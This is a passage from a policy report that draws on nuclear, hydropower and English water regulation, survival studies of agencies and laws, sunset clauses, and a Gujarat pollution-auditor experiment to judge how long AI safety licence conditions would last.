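Companies complained that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept adding requirements to plants it had already approved, and in 1985 the NRC tightened its rule on when it could impose these "backfits". A backfit is a new or changed requirement that makes a company alter a licensed plant's design, equipment or procedures. The current Code of Federal Regulations normally requires the NRC to show that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

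The NRC explained in guidelines from 1990 that a backfit is exempt from the cost test if it brings a plant into compliance with rules or commitments that already apply to it, or if it secures "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* summarises a 1987 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to comply, and the court upheld the new version.

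The cost test is hard on measures against rare disasters. Suppose a filter costs $15 million, the reactor has 20 years left to run, and the filter would prevent $30 billion of harm in an accident that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Ignoring interest, the expected benefit is

20 × (1/100,000) × $30 billion = $6 million,

so the filter fails. It would pass if the annual chance were above 1 in 40,000. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so an error in a risk model can decide whether the public gets the protection.

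No statute or rule defines "adequate protection" in numbers. If the commissioners call a measure necessary for adequate protection, its cost is irrelevant, but if they call it an improvement, the staff have to prove that it is worth the money. The rule protects companies from arbitrary demands, as intended, but it puts no similar burden on a company that asks for a requirement to be removed.

It can also stop the NRC from correcting its earlier decisions. In 2015 NRC staff told two Illinois plants, Byron and Braidwood, to fix what the staff now considered a mistake in a safety analysis that the NRC had accepted years before. The staff treated this as a compliance issue, which needed no cost test. The owner appealed, and in 2016 the NRC's top staff official sided with the owner, reasoning that the agency had changed its view of the standard and could not call the earlier approval a mistake.

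### Fukushima and the vote of 2019

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within a year the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators, improve the vents on some older reactors and install better gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. It also told every plant to recalculate its risk from earthquakes and floods. The NRC used the adequate-protection exception to require the portable equipment and vent improvements without a cost test, and it exempted the gauges from the backfit rule.

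The remaining proposals had to pass the usual cost-benefit test, and several failed. NRC staff wanted filters on the vents of 31 reactors similar to those at Fukushima, at roughly $15 million each. Their calculations did not show that the benefit exceeded the cost, so they argued instead that a plant should have several independent layers of protection. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and abandoned the idea in 2015.

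In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to make the order on portable equipment a permanent rule. The majority removed a provision in the staff's draft that would have required the equipment to withstand the newly calculated earthquakes and floods, preferring to deal with those hazards site by site. The plants kept the pumps, but some did not have to protect them against the largest flood their own studies now predicted.

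The accidents explain the timing of these changes better than the licence terms do. The NRC could already have required emergency plans before 1979 and portable pumps before 2011. It acted within about a year of each accident, then became more cautious about imposing requirements, with the cost test in 1985 and the narrower rule in 2019. This fits Weingast's view that strictness follows public attention, although two accidents are a small sample.

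The licence's length explains very little. The NRC can change the conditions at any time if it meets the backfit rule, and at renewal it examines ageing equipment and environmental effects but does not reconsider the plant's whole set of safety requirements. A 20-year licence would therefore have given the public few extra chances to demand stricter conditions.

### The overhaul of 2024 to 2026

Recent pressure to loosen nuclear regulation has come from elected politicians of both parties as well as the industry. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 13 in the House. The act cut fees for companies developing new reactor types and set deadlines for some reviews. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

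President Trump went much further in May 2025 with an executive order. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the NRC had to revise its regulations comprehensively, balancing safety against the benefits of nuclear energy, and decide on applications to build and operate a reactor within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a specific reason. An earlier order had put the rules of independent agencies under White House review.

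The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish. In March 2026, its officials expected to publish 21 proposed rules by July and were preparing six more final rules, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026). The most far-reaching proposals came late. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page rule that might be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that a proposed overhaul of licensing and oversight would cover existing plants as well as new applicants.

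It was 22 October before the NRC announced the first major change to its reactor regulations that it had finalised under the order. The rule lets companies support an application with test results from reactors that the energy or defence departments have authorised, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants still have to meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their plant differs from the test reactor. How much the rule weakens the check will depend on how closely NRC staff examine those differences under a deadline.

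In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that Congress created in the 1950s. It will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supported the change. As with the FCC and children's television, a statute prevented the commissioners from abolishing the committee but left them free to narrow its work.

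The NRC has also begun to put end dates on its own rules. Under a measure that took effect in January 2026, several regulations will lapse after a year unless the NRC acts to keep them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Staff had to justify adding requirements under the backfit rule, and now they also have to justify keeping these regulations.

Supporters of the overhaul have a serious argument. The executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) accuses the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the downsides of its caution. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Coal and gas plants often ran instead, and their air pollution kills people every year. The NRC (2026) maintains it has become faster without sacrificing safety.

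Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, which brought the 1987 case, reply that the White House is taking away the independence that made the NRC credible. They also doubt that regulation caused the shortage of new plants. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Supporters see the industry's good safety record as evidence that the rules are stricter than necessary, while critics see it as evidence that they work.

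The overhaul happened because politicians wanted more electricity, not because of an accident, a scandal or the end of a licence. The order names artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear power could supply. The Atomic Energy Act still requires adequate protection regardless of cost, but the commissioners decide what counts as adequate, and the president appoints them.

### Hydropower conditions that the licensor cannot remove

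Other agencies have much more authority over American hydropower licences than over nuclear ones. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses private and municipal dams for up to 50 years at first and for 30 to 50 years on renewal. It must give electricity generation and the environment equal consideration, but several other agencies can add their own conditions.

| Condition | Who sets it | Can FERC refuse it? |
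|---|---|---|
| Protection of federal or tribal land that the project occupies | The department in charge of the land | No |
| Ladders or other routes for fish past the dam | The Interior or Commerce Department | No |
| Compliance with state water-quality standards | The state water agency | No |
| Other measures for fish and wildlife | State and federal wildlife agencies | Yes, if it gives reasons |

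Two Supreme Court cases settled most of this. In *Escondido Mutual Water Co. v. La Jolla Band of Mission Indians* (1984), FERC had rejected conditions that the Interior Department wanted for a canal crossing tribal reservations in California. The Court ruled that FERC had to include them in any licence it issued, even if it disagreed with them. FERC could still refuse the licence, and the company could challenge the conditions in court.

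The second case, *PUD No. 1 of Jefferson County v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994), concerned a planned dam on the Dosewallips River in Washington State. The state required a minimum flow of 100 to 200 cubic feet per second, depending on the season, to protect salmon and steelhead. The developers argued that a state could regulate the water's quality but not its amount. The Court disagreed, seven to two, because a river with too little water cannot support fish even if the water is clean.

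These conditions are hard for a dam owner to bargain away, because an owner that wins over FERC must still persuade a fisheries agency with a different mission and different supporters. Unlike FERC, that agency mostly doesn't have to consider electricity prices.

The industry complained to Congress that agencies imposed expensive conditions without having to prove their facts or consider what the power was worth. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave everyone involved in a licence application, including environmental groups, the right to a trial-type hearing, in which a judge hears witnesses on the disputed facts and must rule within about 90 days. A company can also propose a cheaper alternative, and the federal agency must accept any alternative that protects the land or fish well enough. Neither right applies to conditions set by states.

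The Act weakened the conditions less than one might expect. By 2010 companies and others had used the new rights in 25 of 103 eligible cases, and only three hearings had ended in a decision. One concerned four dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Their owner, PacifiCorp, disputed the evidence that salmon needed a way past them, and in 2006 the judge sided mostly with the agencies. Fish ladders would have cost more than removing the dams. PacifiCorp chose removal, and contractors finished the work in 2024.

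States can set conditions that FERC cannot remove, but they lose that power if they don't act on a request for certification within a year. For a long time, states and companies avoided the deadline by having the company withdraw its request and submit it again. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled, in another case about the Klamath dams, that California and Oregon had given up their power by agreeing to do this.

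Hydropower licences change very little between renewals. The Federal Power Act lets FERC alter a licence only with the company's agreement, so FERC issues licences with clauses, called reopeners, that let it order changes later. A standard reopener covers changes for fish and wildlife, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. FERC has rarely used reopeners against a company's wishes, partly because it has to justify the cost of the change and partly because nothing requires it to reopen a licence.

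The DeSabla-Centerville project in northern California shows how little a reopener can achieve. FERC licensed it in 1980. In 1999 the government listed the local spring-run Chinook salmon as threatened, and thousands of the fish later died in warm water below the dams. A fishing group asked FERC to consult the fisheries agency about changing how the project ran. FERC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2006 because FERC's power to reopen a licence did not oblige it to do so.

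That licence expired in 2009, but the project kept running on annual licences with the old terms. The Klamath dams also ran on annual licences with the old terms for 16 years after their 50-year licence ended in 2006. An owner therefore benefits from delay if it expects the new conditions to be stricter.

The involvement of a second agency besides FERC best explains why hydropower licences carry strong conditions, and the length of the licences why those conditions arrive so late. A dam licensed in 1956 could run for half a century without a fish ladder, even though Congress had passed most of the country's environmental laws by 1980. Accidents have had less influence on these conditions, because fish populations usually decline slowly. They have more influence on the rules for the structural safety of dams, which FERC oversees itself.

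FERC did revoke one licence over safety, that of the Edenville Dam in Michigan, in 2018, after the owner had failed for years to enlarge the spillways. The owner could no longer sell electricity from the dam, but the dam remained and passed to a state regulator with fewer staff and a weaker standard. It collapsed in May 2020 after heavy rain, and about 10,000 people had to leave their homes. Investigators blamed loose sand in the embankment. Larger spillways would not have fixed that weakness, though a lower lake would have put less strain on the embankment.

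### English water: 25 years' notice

English water companies, which the government privatised in 1989, hold licences with no end date. Under the *Water Industry Act 1991*, the government can end a licence by giving the period of notice set in it. Ofwat's *Thames Water Consolidated Appointment* (2024), the licence of the company that serves London, requires at least 25 years' notice. If the government had given notice in December 2026, Thames Water could have kept its licence until December 2051.

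The notice period was originally ten years, and no notice could expire before August 2014. Ofwat, the economic regulator, proposed the longer term in July 2002. It explained in *Water Industry Act 1991, Section 13* (2002) that investors were growing nervous as 2004 approached, the last year in which the government could give notice that would expire in August 2014. Their uncertainty could raise borrowing costs, which customers would pay. Ofwat added that it could still act against a company that performed badly and, as a last resort, recommend that a court appoint a special administrator.

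A special administrator runs a failing water company, keeps the water flowing and looks for a new owner. This is the main way to remove a company without waiting 25 years. The High Court can appoint one if the company cannot pay its debts, or if it breaks a main duty or an enforcement order so seriously that it should not keep its licence. The government can also replace a company that agrees to go, and a rival can take on sites the existing company does not serve or very large customers who want to switch.

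No water company has entered special administration, and the power to seek it for bad performance has proved weak. In *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), the House of Commons environment committee (EFRA) found the law so vague that an application based on performance alone would risk a legal battle, which left insolvency as the only credible route.

The companies began with almost no debt, but Ofwat had little control over how much they borrowed. Until 1995 the government held a golden share in each large company, which stopped anyone from controlling more than 15% of the votes. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim report* recounts that ministers let these shares lapse, and that by 2008 seven of the ten companies had left the stock market. Ofwat could assess a new owner and attach conditions, but it could not block a purchase. Thames Water's debt rose from about £3.4 billion to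 £10.8 billion between 2006 and 2017, while a group led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned it.

Thames Water's licence contains an automatic financial trigger. The company must hold investment-grade credit ratings from two agencies. If it loses one, or looks likely to fall below the lowest acceptable grade, it needs Ofwat's approval to pay dividends or make most other transfers to its parent companies. Like a reactor's technical specifications, this restriction takes effect without an investigation. But it applies only after the debt has become dangerous, and stopping dividends does not repay existing debt.

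Thames Water's shareholders refused to put in more money in March 2024. That July the company lost its investment-grade ratings, which broke the licence condition requiring it to keep them. Ofwat placed it under closer supervision. In May 2025 Ofwat fined it £122.7 million over sewage and dividends, then let it postpone most of the payment. MPs described a "doom loop" in which fines leave the company with less to spend on the repairs that would prevent more fines. The MPs expected it to incur over £900 million in penalties over five years.

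The licence's length helps explain this, because the threat of losing a licence in 25 years does not worry a manager or investor who plans to leave in ten. But even ten years' notice would have been too slow, and the lack of control over debt probably did more damage. Until 2022 Ofwat also needed a company's consent to change its licence, unless it won a case before the competition authority. Spiller and his colleagues praised such British licences for protecting investors from the state, but that protection also slowed attempts to restrain those investors.

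Other agencies had more influence on paper than in practice. Ofwat cannot refuse to fund work that the environmental regulators consider legally necessary, so the Environment Agency can impose conditions much as a fisheries agency can on a dam. But the Agency inspected only 1% of the 8,780 environmental improvements that companies reported finishing in one five-year period, and it relied heavily on companies to monitor their own sewage works. Drinking water has a separate inspectorate and much more frequent testing, and in 2023 99.97% of samples in England met the standard. The environmental and drinking water standards both came from outside Ofwat, so having a second agency cannot alone explain the difference. Tap water is also easier to test than a river, and customers notice sooner when it is bad.

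No single accident changed English water regulation. Monitors on sewage overflows, which companies finished installing in 2023, gave campaigners an annual count of spills, and one water company's financial crisis added to public anger. The Environment Agency had by then received more money for inspections, and its criminal investigations of water companies rose by 145% between July 2024 and May 2025.

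The government asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the whole system. The *Final Report* of his Independent Water Commission (2025) blames Ofwat for relying too much on statistical comparisons between companies and overseeing their finances too little. It adds that governments had until recently encouraged Ofwat to do less. Capture is therefore only part of the explanation, since ministers at the time wanted light regulation and low bills.

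Cunliffe recommended replacing England's existing regulators with a single one whose staff know each company well and can step in early. It could block unsuitable owners and, according to Oxera's *The Independent Water Commission* (2025), set a minimum level of capital. A government White Paper in January 2026 accepted most of this but left many details for later, according to Clifford Chance's *Reforming the UK water industry* (2026). Parliament had already passed the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025, which lets the regulator ban bonuses and makes it easier to fine companies and jail executives who obstruct investigations. In *Water after the Cunliffe Commission*, the economist Dieter Helm dismisses the promise to jail polluting directors as "performance politics", because the new powers were much narrower than ministers had suggested.

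Thames Water needed rescuing before the reforms could take effect. Its debt had reached £19.81 billion by the end of September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan*, 2026). London & Valley Water, a group of more than 100 creditors, offered to take over the company and asked for relief from fines as part of the deal. In September the MPs urged the government to refuse, arguing that leniency would reward failure. They also found that the licence's safeguards on owners did not cover the creditors, because the rules define an owner as a shareholder.

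The creditors' latest offer would put £3.5 billion of new equity into Thames Water and write off £6.4 billion of its debt (Reuters, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). It would also give the government a golden share, 31 years after ministers let the original ones lapse. The company's board backed the plan on 2 December, but Ofwat had not yet decided (Wraight, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, 2026). If Ofwat refuses and the money runs out, the government could at last put the company into special administration for insolvency.

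## Statistical studies of how long laws, programmes and agencies last

Several political scientists have listed every American agency, programme, major law or executive order of a certain kind and recorded how long each lasted. This method avoids the bias towards famous failures in case histories. Nobody has done this for licence conditions, so the studies cannot be used to estimate the odds that an AI safety condition will survive. They are more useful for comparing how long different legal forms last, such as statutes and executive orders, and for showing when rules are most at risk.

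### The arithmetic of survival

A rule with a constant hazard rate of 10% a year has a 90% chance of surviving any one year. Its chance of lasting thirty years is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Halving the hazard rate to 5% makes the thirty-year chance about five times as large.

| Yearly hazard | Time until half the rules have ended | Chance of lasting thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 55% |
| 3% | 23 years | 40% |
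| 5% | 14 years | 21% |
| 10% | 7 years | 4% |

The same arithmetic can compare a permanent condition with one that expires unless renewed. Suppose a condition runs for seven years at a time, has a 70% chance of renewal each time and cannot end mid-term. It needs three renewals to last 28 years, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. A permanent condition with a 3% yearly hazard has a 43% chance. These inputs are illustrative, and a modest change would reverse the result. With an 80% chance of renewal, the seven-year condition would be more likely to last that long, at 51%.

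The two conditions also differ less when compared by years of protection. On average, the seven-year condition would be in force for about 18 of the 28 years and the permanent one for about 19, because nothing can end the seven-year condition during its first term. But if AI models become more dangerous over time, the later years matter more, which favours the permanent condition.

Researchers have to estimate real hazards from data, and many of the rules in any data set are still in force when the study stops. If a study ends in 1997 and an agency that opened in 1990 is still running, the researcher knows only that it lasted at least seven years. Leaving it out would make agencies look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis, a method common in medical research, counts the agency as at risk of closing during those seven years, without assuming when it will close. Many of these studies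 use a version called the Cox model, which estimates how much a factor, such as a hostile president, multiplies the hazard. The researcher does not have to assume beforehand whether the hazard rises or falls with age.

### Agencies and programmes

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman helped spread the idea that government agencies hardly ever die. In the 1970s he found that only 27 of the 421 agencies he studied had closed. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman had compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those in 1973. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would be on neither list, so the sample favoured durable agencies.

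Lewis used the government's manual to list 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had closed. His article gives 62%, which does not match its own counts. Over the 6,550 agency-years covered, the average closure rate was about 3.8% a year. If this rate were constant, about 31% of agencies would last thirty years.

The risk of closure varied widely between agencies. In Lewis's Cox model, an agency created by statute was about half as likely to close as one the executive branch created alone. The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, since the agency's defenders then had no branch from which to block a closure. It was more than three times as high when one party had full control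 at the agency's creation and the other had full control later.

Lewis concluded that an agency's design does little to protect a policy if a later government can easily close the agency. This casts doubt on the theory, associated with McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, that politicians can protect a policy through agency design. He suggested that a specific statute, procedural rules or budget arrangements might work better. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) later found that agencies more insulated from the president do last longer, so design still makes some difference.

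Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being closed rises at first, peaks about five years after it opens and then falls. This contradicts a popular view that agencies become safer with every year they survive. Their explanation is that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is worth keeping. They also predicted fewer closures when the deficit is high, because closing an agency costs money. The five-year peak supports Patashnik's view that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade.

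Suppose a new AI regulator faces a 10% risk of being terminated in each of its first five years and a 1% risk each year afterwards. Its chance of lasting thirty years would be 46%, but if it survived the first five, its chance of lasting the next 25 would be 78%.

Good performance may not do much to help an agency survive. Between 1989 and 2012, British executive agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of press coverage.

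Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed the domestic programmes that Congress set up between 1971 and 2003. They distinguished ending a programme from restructuring it or changing its budget, and found that endings and restructurings were both common. They argued that a programme is in most danger when the party make-up of Congress differs substantially from that of the Congress that created it. Their budget data come closer to measuring enforcement than anything in Lewis's study, because a law that requires inspections has little effect if Congress stops funding the inspectors.

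### Major laws

Congress often changes a law without ending it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied what makes a major law likely to keep its original form. They argue that this depends partly on politics at the time of enactment, particularly whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency and how far apart the House and Senate were. They also expected complex laws to change more, because nobody can be sure how such laws will work. Frontier AI legislation is likely to be complex. But they counted a law as changed whether Congress had strengthened or weakened it, so frequent amendments would not necessarily mean weaker safety conditions.

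Outright repeal of a major law is rare. Jordan Ragusa first applied survival analysis to repeals in a 2010 study of landmark laws passed since 1951. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, identified 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about two every three years. This count alone does not give a hazard rate, which also depends on how many major laws were in force.

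The repeals come in bursts. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), they are more frequent when a united party takes control of Congress after a long time in the minority, and less frequent when the House and Senate are politically far apart. An AI safety law may therefore be most at risk in the year after its opponents win an election decisively. A company that wanted the law repealed could spend little for a decade and then lobby hard after such an election.

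Policies that voters decide in referendums seem to last longer. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, a summary of recent research on referendums, puts a policy's half-life at about 50 years. The hazard is higher in the first few decades and much lower afterwards, so the share of policies still in force after thirty years is probably below the 66% that a constant hazard with the same half-life (1.4% a year) would give.

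The same research found that policies were less likely to last if public interest in their subject grew after the vote. The effect was modest, but it is a reason to expect AI rules to be less durable than the average policy, because far more people and companies will probably care about them in 2040 than when lawmakers wrote them.

### Executive orders

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) uses survival analysis to study how long orders from 1937 to 2013 lasted. Its results support the expectation that presidents revoke orders whose policies they disagree with, but the political effects are weaker if one leaves out the more than 360 old orders that President Reagan revoked at once in 1986. Those orders, which his staff described as obsolete or inactive, account for nearly a quarter of all the revocations in the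 data.

Even so, presidents never revoked about three quarters of the orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. The typical chance of revocation during the following presidential term was 11%. The risk was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Presidents also amend and supersede orders. *Between Two Fires* found that they had altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. It counted 31% as revoked, 21% as amended and 9% as superseded, with some orders in more than one group. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile Congress or high public disapproval.

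These averages include many orders that no later president had reason to change. Contested rules can last a much shorter time. President Reagan barred American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, and every president since then who took over from the other party has reversed the policy. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda. Thrower (2025), in *Trump’s executive orders can make change*, described Trump's orders as an attempt to undo much of Biden's legacy.

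Some executive orders have effects that outlast them. A 2015 order by President Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had passed on to police forces. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the military had scrapped much of the equipment. Presidents revoked 21% of orders that sold, moved or set aside government property, compared with 30% of other orders.

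An AI release control has the opposite weakness. A president can lift it in a day, and if a developer then publishes the files that make up a model, no later president can get every copy back. Lifting the control can therefore have a permanent effect, while a government that wants stricter rules can only be sure of keeping them until the next election.

*Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of executive policy, suggests that an order can last by strengthening the groups that support it, so that a later president meets more resistance. An order requiring outside tests of AI models might do this if it created a profitable testing industry before the next change of president. That is not much time, and the orders in the data that lasted did not need a new industry to defend them. The review framework that the executive branch has used since June 2026 would be safer in a statute.

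### What the studies count as an ending

Lewis counted an agency as closed if it lost its name, location and some of its functions, even if much of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Libgober (2020) calls such questions of definition the main difficulty in the debate about how long agencies survive. Kaufman's looser definition yields more continuity than the formal one Carpenter and Lewis used.

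For a licence condition, the more serious error is probably to count an agency as surviving after it has dropped its rules. The Federal Communications Commission has existed since 1934, so it has survived by Lewis's definition, although it dropped most of its rules on programmes. Each study's method would misclassify some of the ways a duty to test AI models could end.

| Study | What counts | AI case it would misread |
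|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Closure of an agency | The regulator stays open but stops requiring tests. |
| Berry and colleagues | End, restructuring or budget change of a programme | The budget holds steady while the number of models grows tenfold. |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Change to a major law | Congress makes the test harder, and the study records a change to the original law. |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Major repeal | Congress keeps the law but exempts the largest developers. |
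| Thrower | Revocation of an order | Officials leave the order in force and ignore it. |

These studies also don't measure industry pressure well. They mostly explain endings by elections and party control, which are easy to record for every year since 1946. Lewis's model has no variable for lobbying. If AI companies influenced which party won, or what the winning party wanted to repeal, their influence would appear in the model as an effect of party politics.

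The estimates are therefore a poor basis for saying that an AI condition has, say, a 31% chance of lasting thirty years. The finding that statutes protect an agency better than executive action does is more useful, because it comes from comparing institutions within the same data and is consistent with what happened to the broadcasting rules.

### Sunset clauses

Congress writes end dates into a large share of its laws. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) traces the practice to the colonial legislatures, most of which had standing committees on temporary laws by the mid-1770s. Gersen argues that the only difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law expires if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters a great deal because passing any bill is slow and difficult.

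In the first Congress, some members thought a tax on imports didn't need an end date, since a later Congress could repeal it. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. By the same reasoning, if an AI safety condition has an end date, the president or a single house can block its renewal.

If the House, the Senate and the president each have a 90% chance of supporting a safety condition in the year it expires, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three support renewal is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The condition therefore has a 27% chance of lapsing. A permanent condition would end that year only if all three wanted to repeal it, which has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, chance of happening. The true gap is smaller because politicians act together as parties, but it is the main reason to think that an end date gives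 industry something close to a veto. A developer that could never persuade Congress to repeal a popular safety law might still persuade one committee to delay its renewal.

Some well-known temporary laws fit this pattern. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent. Its beneficiaries were scattered and its opponents were well organised, as they would be for an AI safety condition. The executive branch supported the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress renewed most of its temporary provisions in 2006. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were set to expire in December 2025, which reduced their official ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics predicted that Congress would extend them anyway, and in July 2025 it made most of the individual cuts permanent.

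The best argument for end dates is that they force lawmakers to reconsider a rule. Alexander Hamilton used this argument to defend the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Congress would have to vote on the army in public every two years, and opponents could use each vote to warn people. Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers know little at first and can apply what they have learned when they renew the law. AI is this kind of risk, and a test written in 2026 will probably look crude by 2033.

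Gersen also acknowledges that lawmakers may examine a law less closely at renewal than when they first passed it. Kysar is more critical in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), arguing that temporary laws lack the benefits their supporters describe and harm the political process. She doubts that end dates usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which set dates on which agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them after a review. Within about five years, 35 other American states had passed similar laws. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and few large agencies closed.

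Many of the reviews covered the boards that license occupations, so they are the closest evidence on licensing. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported that they had found only eight cases in forty years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. Reviewers sometimes recommended ending licensing, but members of the occupation usually wanted to keep their licences and lobbied the legislature. This fits Stigler's view that licence holders defend the licence itself, though not necessarily the safety conditions attached to it.

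Supporters also argue that an end date makes a strict rule easier to pass, since opponents know they will get another chance to stop it. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) cite research on the US Congress of 2007 to 2009 that found bills with sunset clauses were more likely to become law. They tested the idea on 1,639 American adults, who each read about a law on drug overdoses or on health care for people with low incomes. They randomly varied whether the law had an end date and whether it leaned liberal or conservative.

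In the experiment, end dates did not raise support for laws overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were members of the public, whereas legislators bargain with one another and may place more value on a second chance to contest a law. Still, the result weakens the case for routinely offering an end date as a concession, particularly if an AI bill's opponents are mostly conservatives.

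In the earlier example, the seven-year condition had a 0.34 chance of reaching year 28 and the permanent one 0.43. If the permanent version had a 40% chance of passing, the temporary version would need about a 50% chance of passing to be as likely to be in force in year 28. An end date might raise the chance that much if it won over a few undecided senators. If it pleased only opponents who still voted against the bill, it would make the condition less likely to last without making the bill more likely to pass.

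*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep affecting behaviour after it expires if that behaviour never depended on enforcement. Comcast, for instance, kept its cheap broadband programme after the condition requiring it ended. An AI developer might likewise keep a testing team it had already hired, though it would be free to ignore the team's results.

Congress can also require reviews of a licence condition without setting a date for the condition to expire. A statute could order the regulator to publish a review every five years and propose changes, while the existing condition stayed in force until Congress or the regulator replaced it. Developers could still use the review to argue for a weaker test, but they could not get one just by preventing Congress and the regulator from acting.

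## Experiments and natural experiments on inspectors and auditors

Reviewing a licence condition is useful only if the people who check compliance report what they find. Economists have studied what makes them do so by assigning auditors and inspections at random, or by studying laws and programmes that had a similar effect. Most of these studies follow companies for only a few years, so they show what makes monitoring work but not how long it keeps working.

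### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required some of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They studied all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

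To check the auditors' readings, engineering colleges took their own samples at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles from boilers, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors also reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Many auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000.

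The old scheme's rules barred an auditor from working for the same factory for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the factory still chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at whatever price it could get | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
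| Rechecks | Very few | Colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

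The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, because the regulator was likely to act on honest reports about them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

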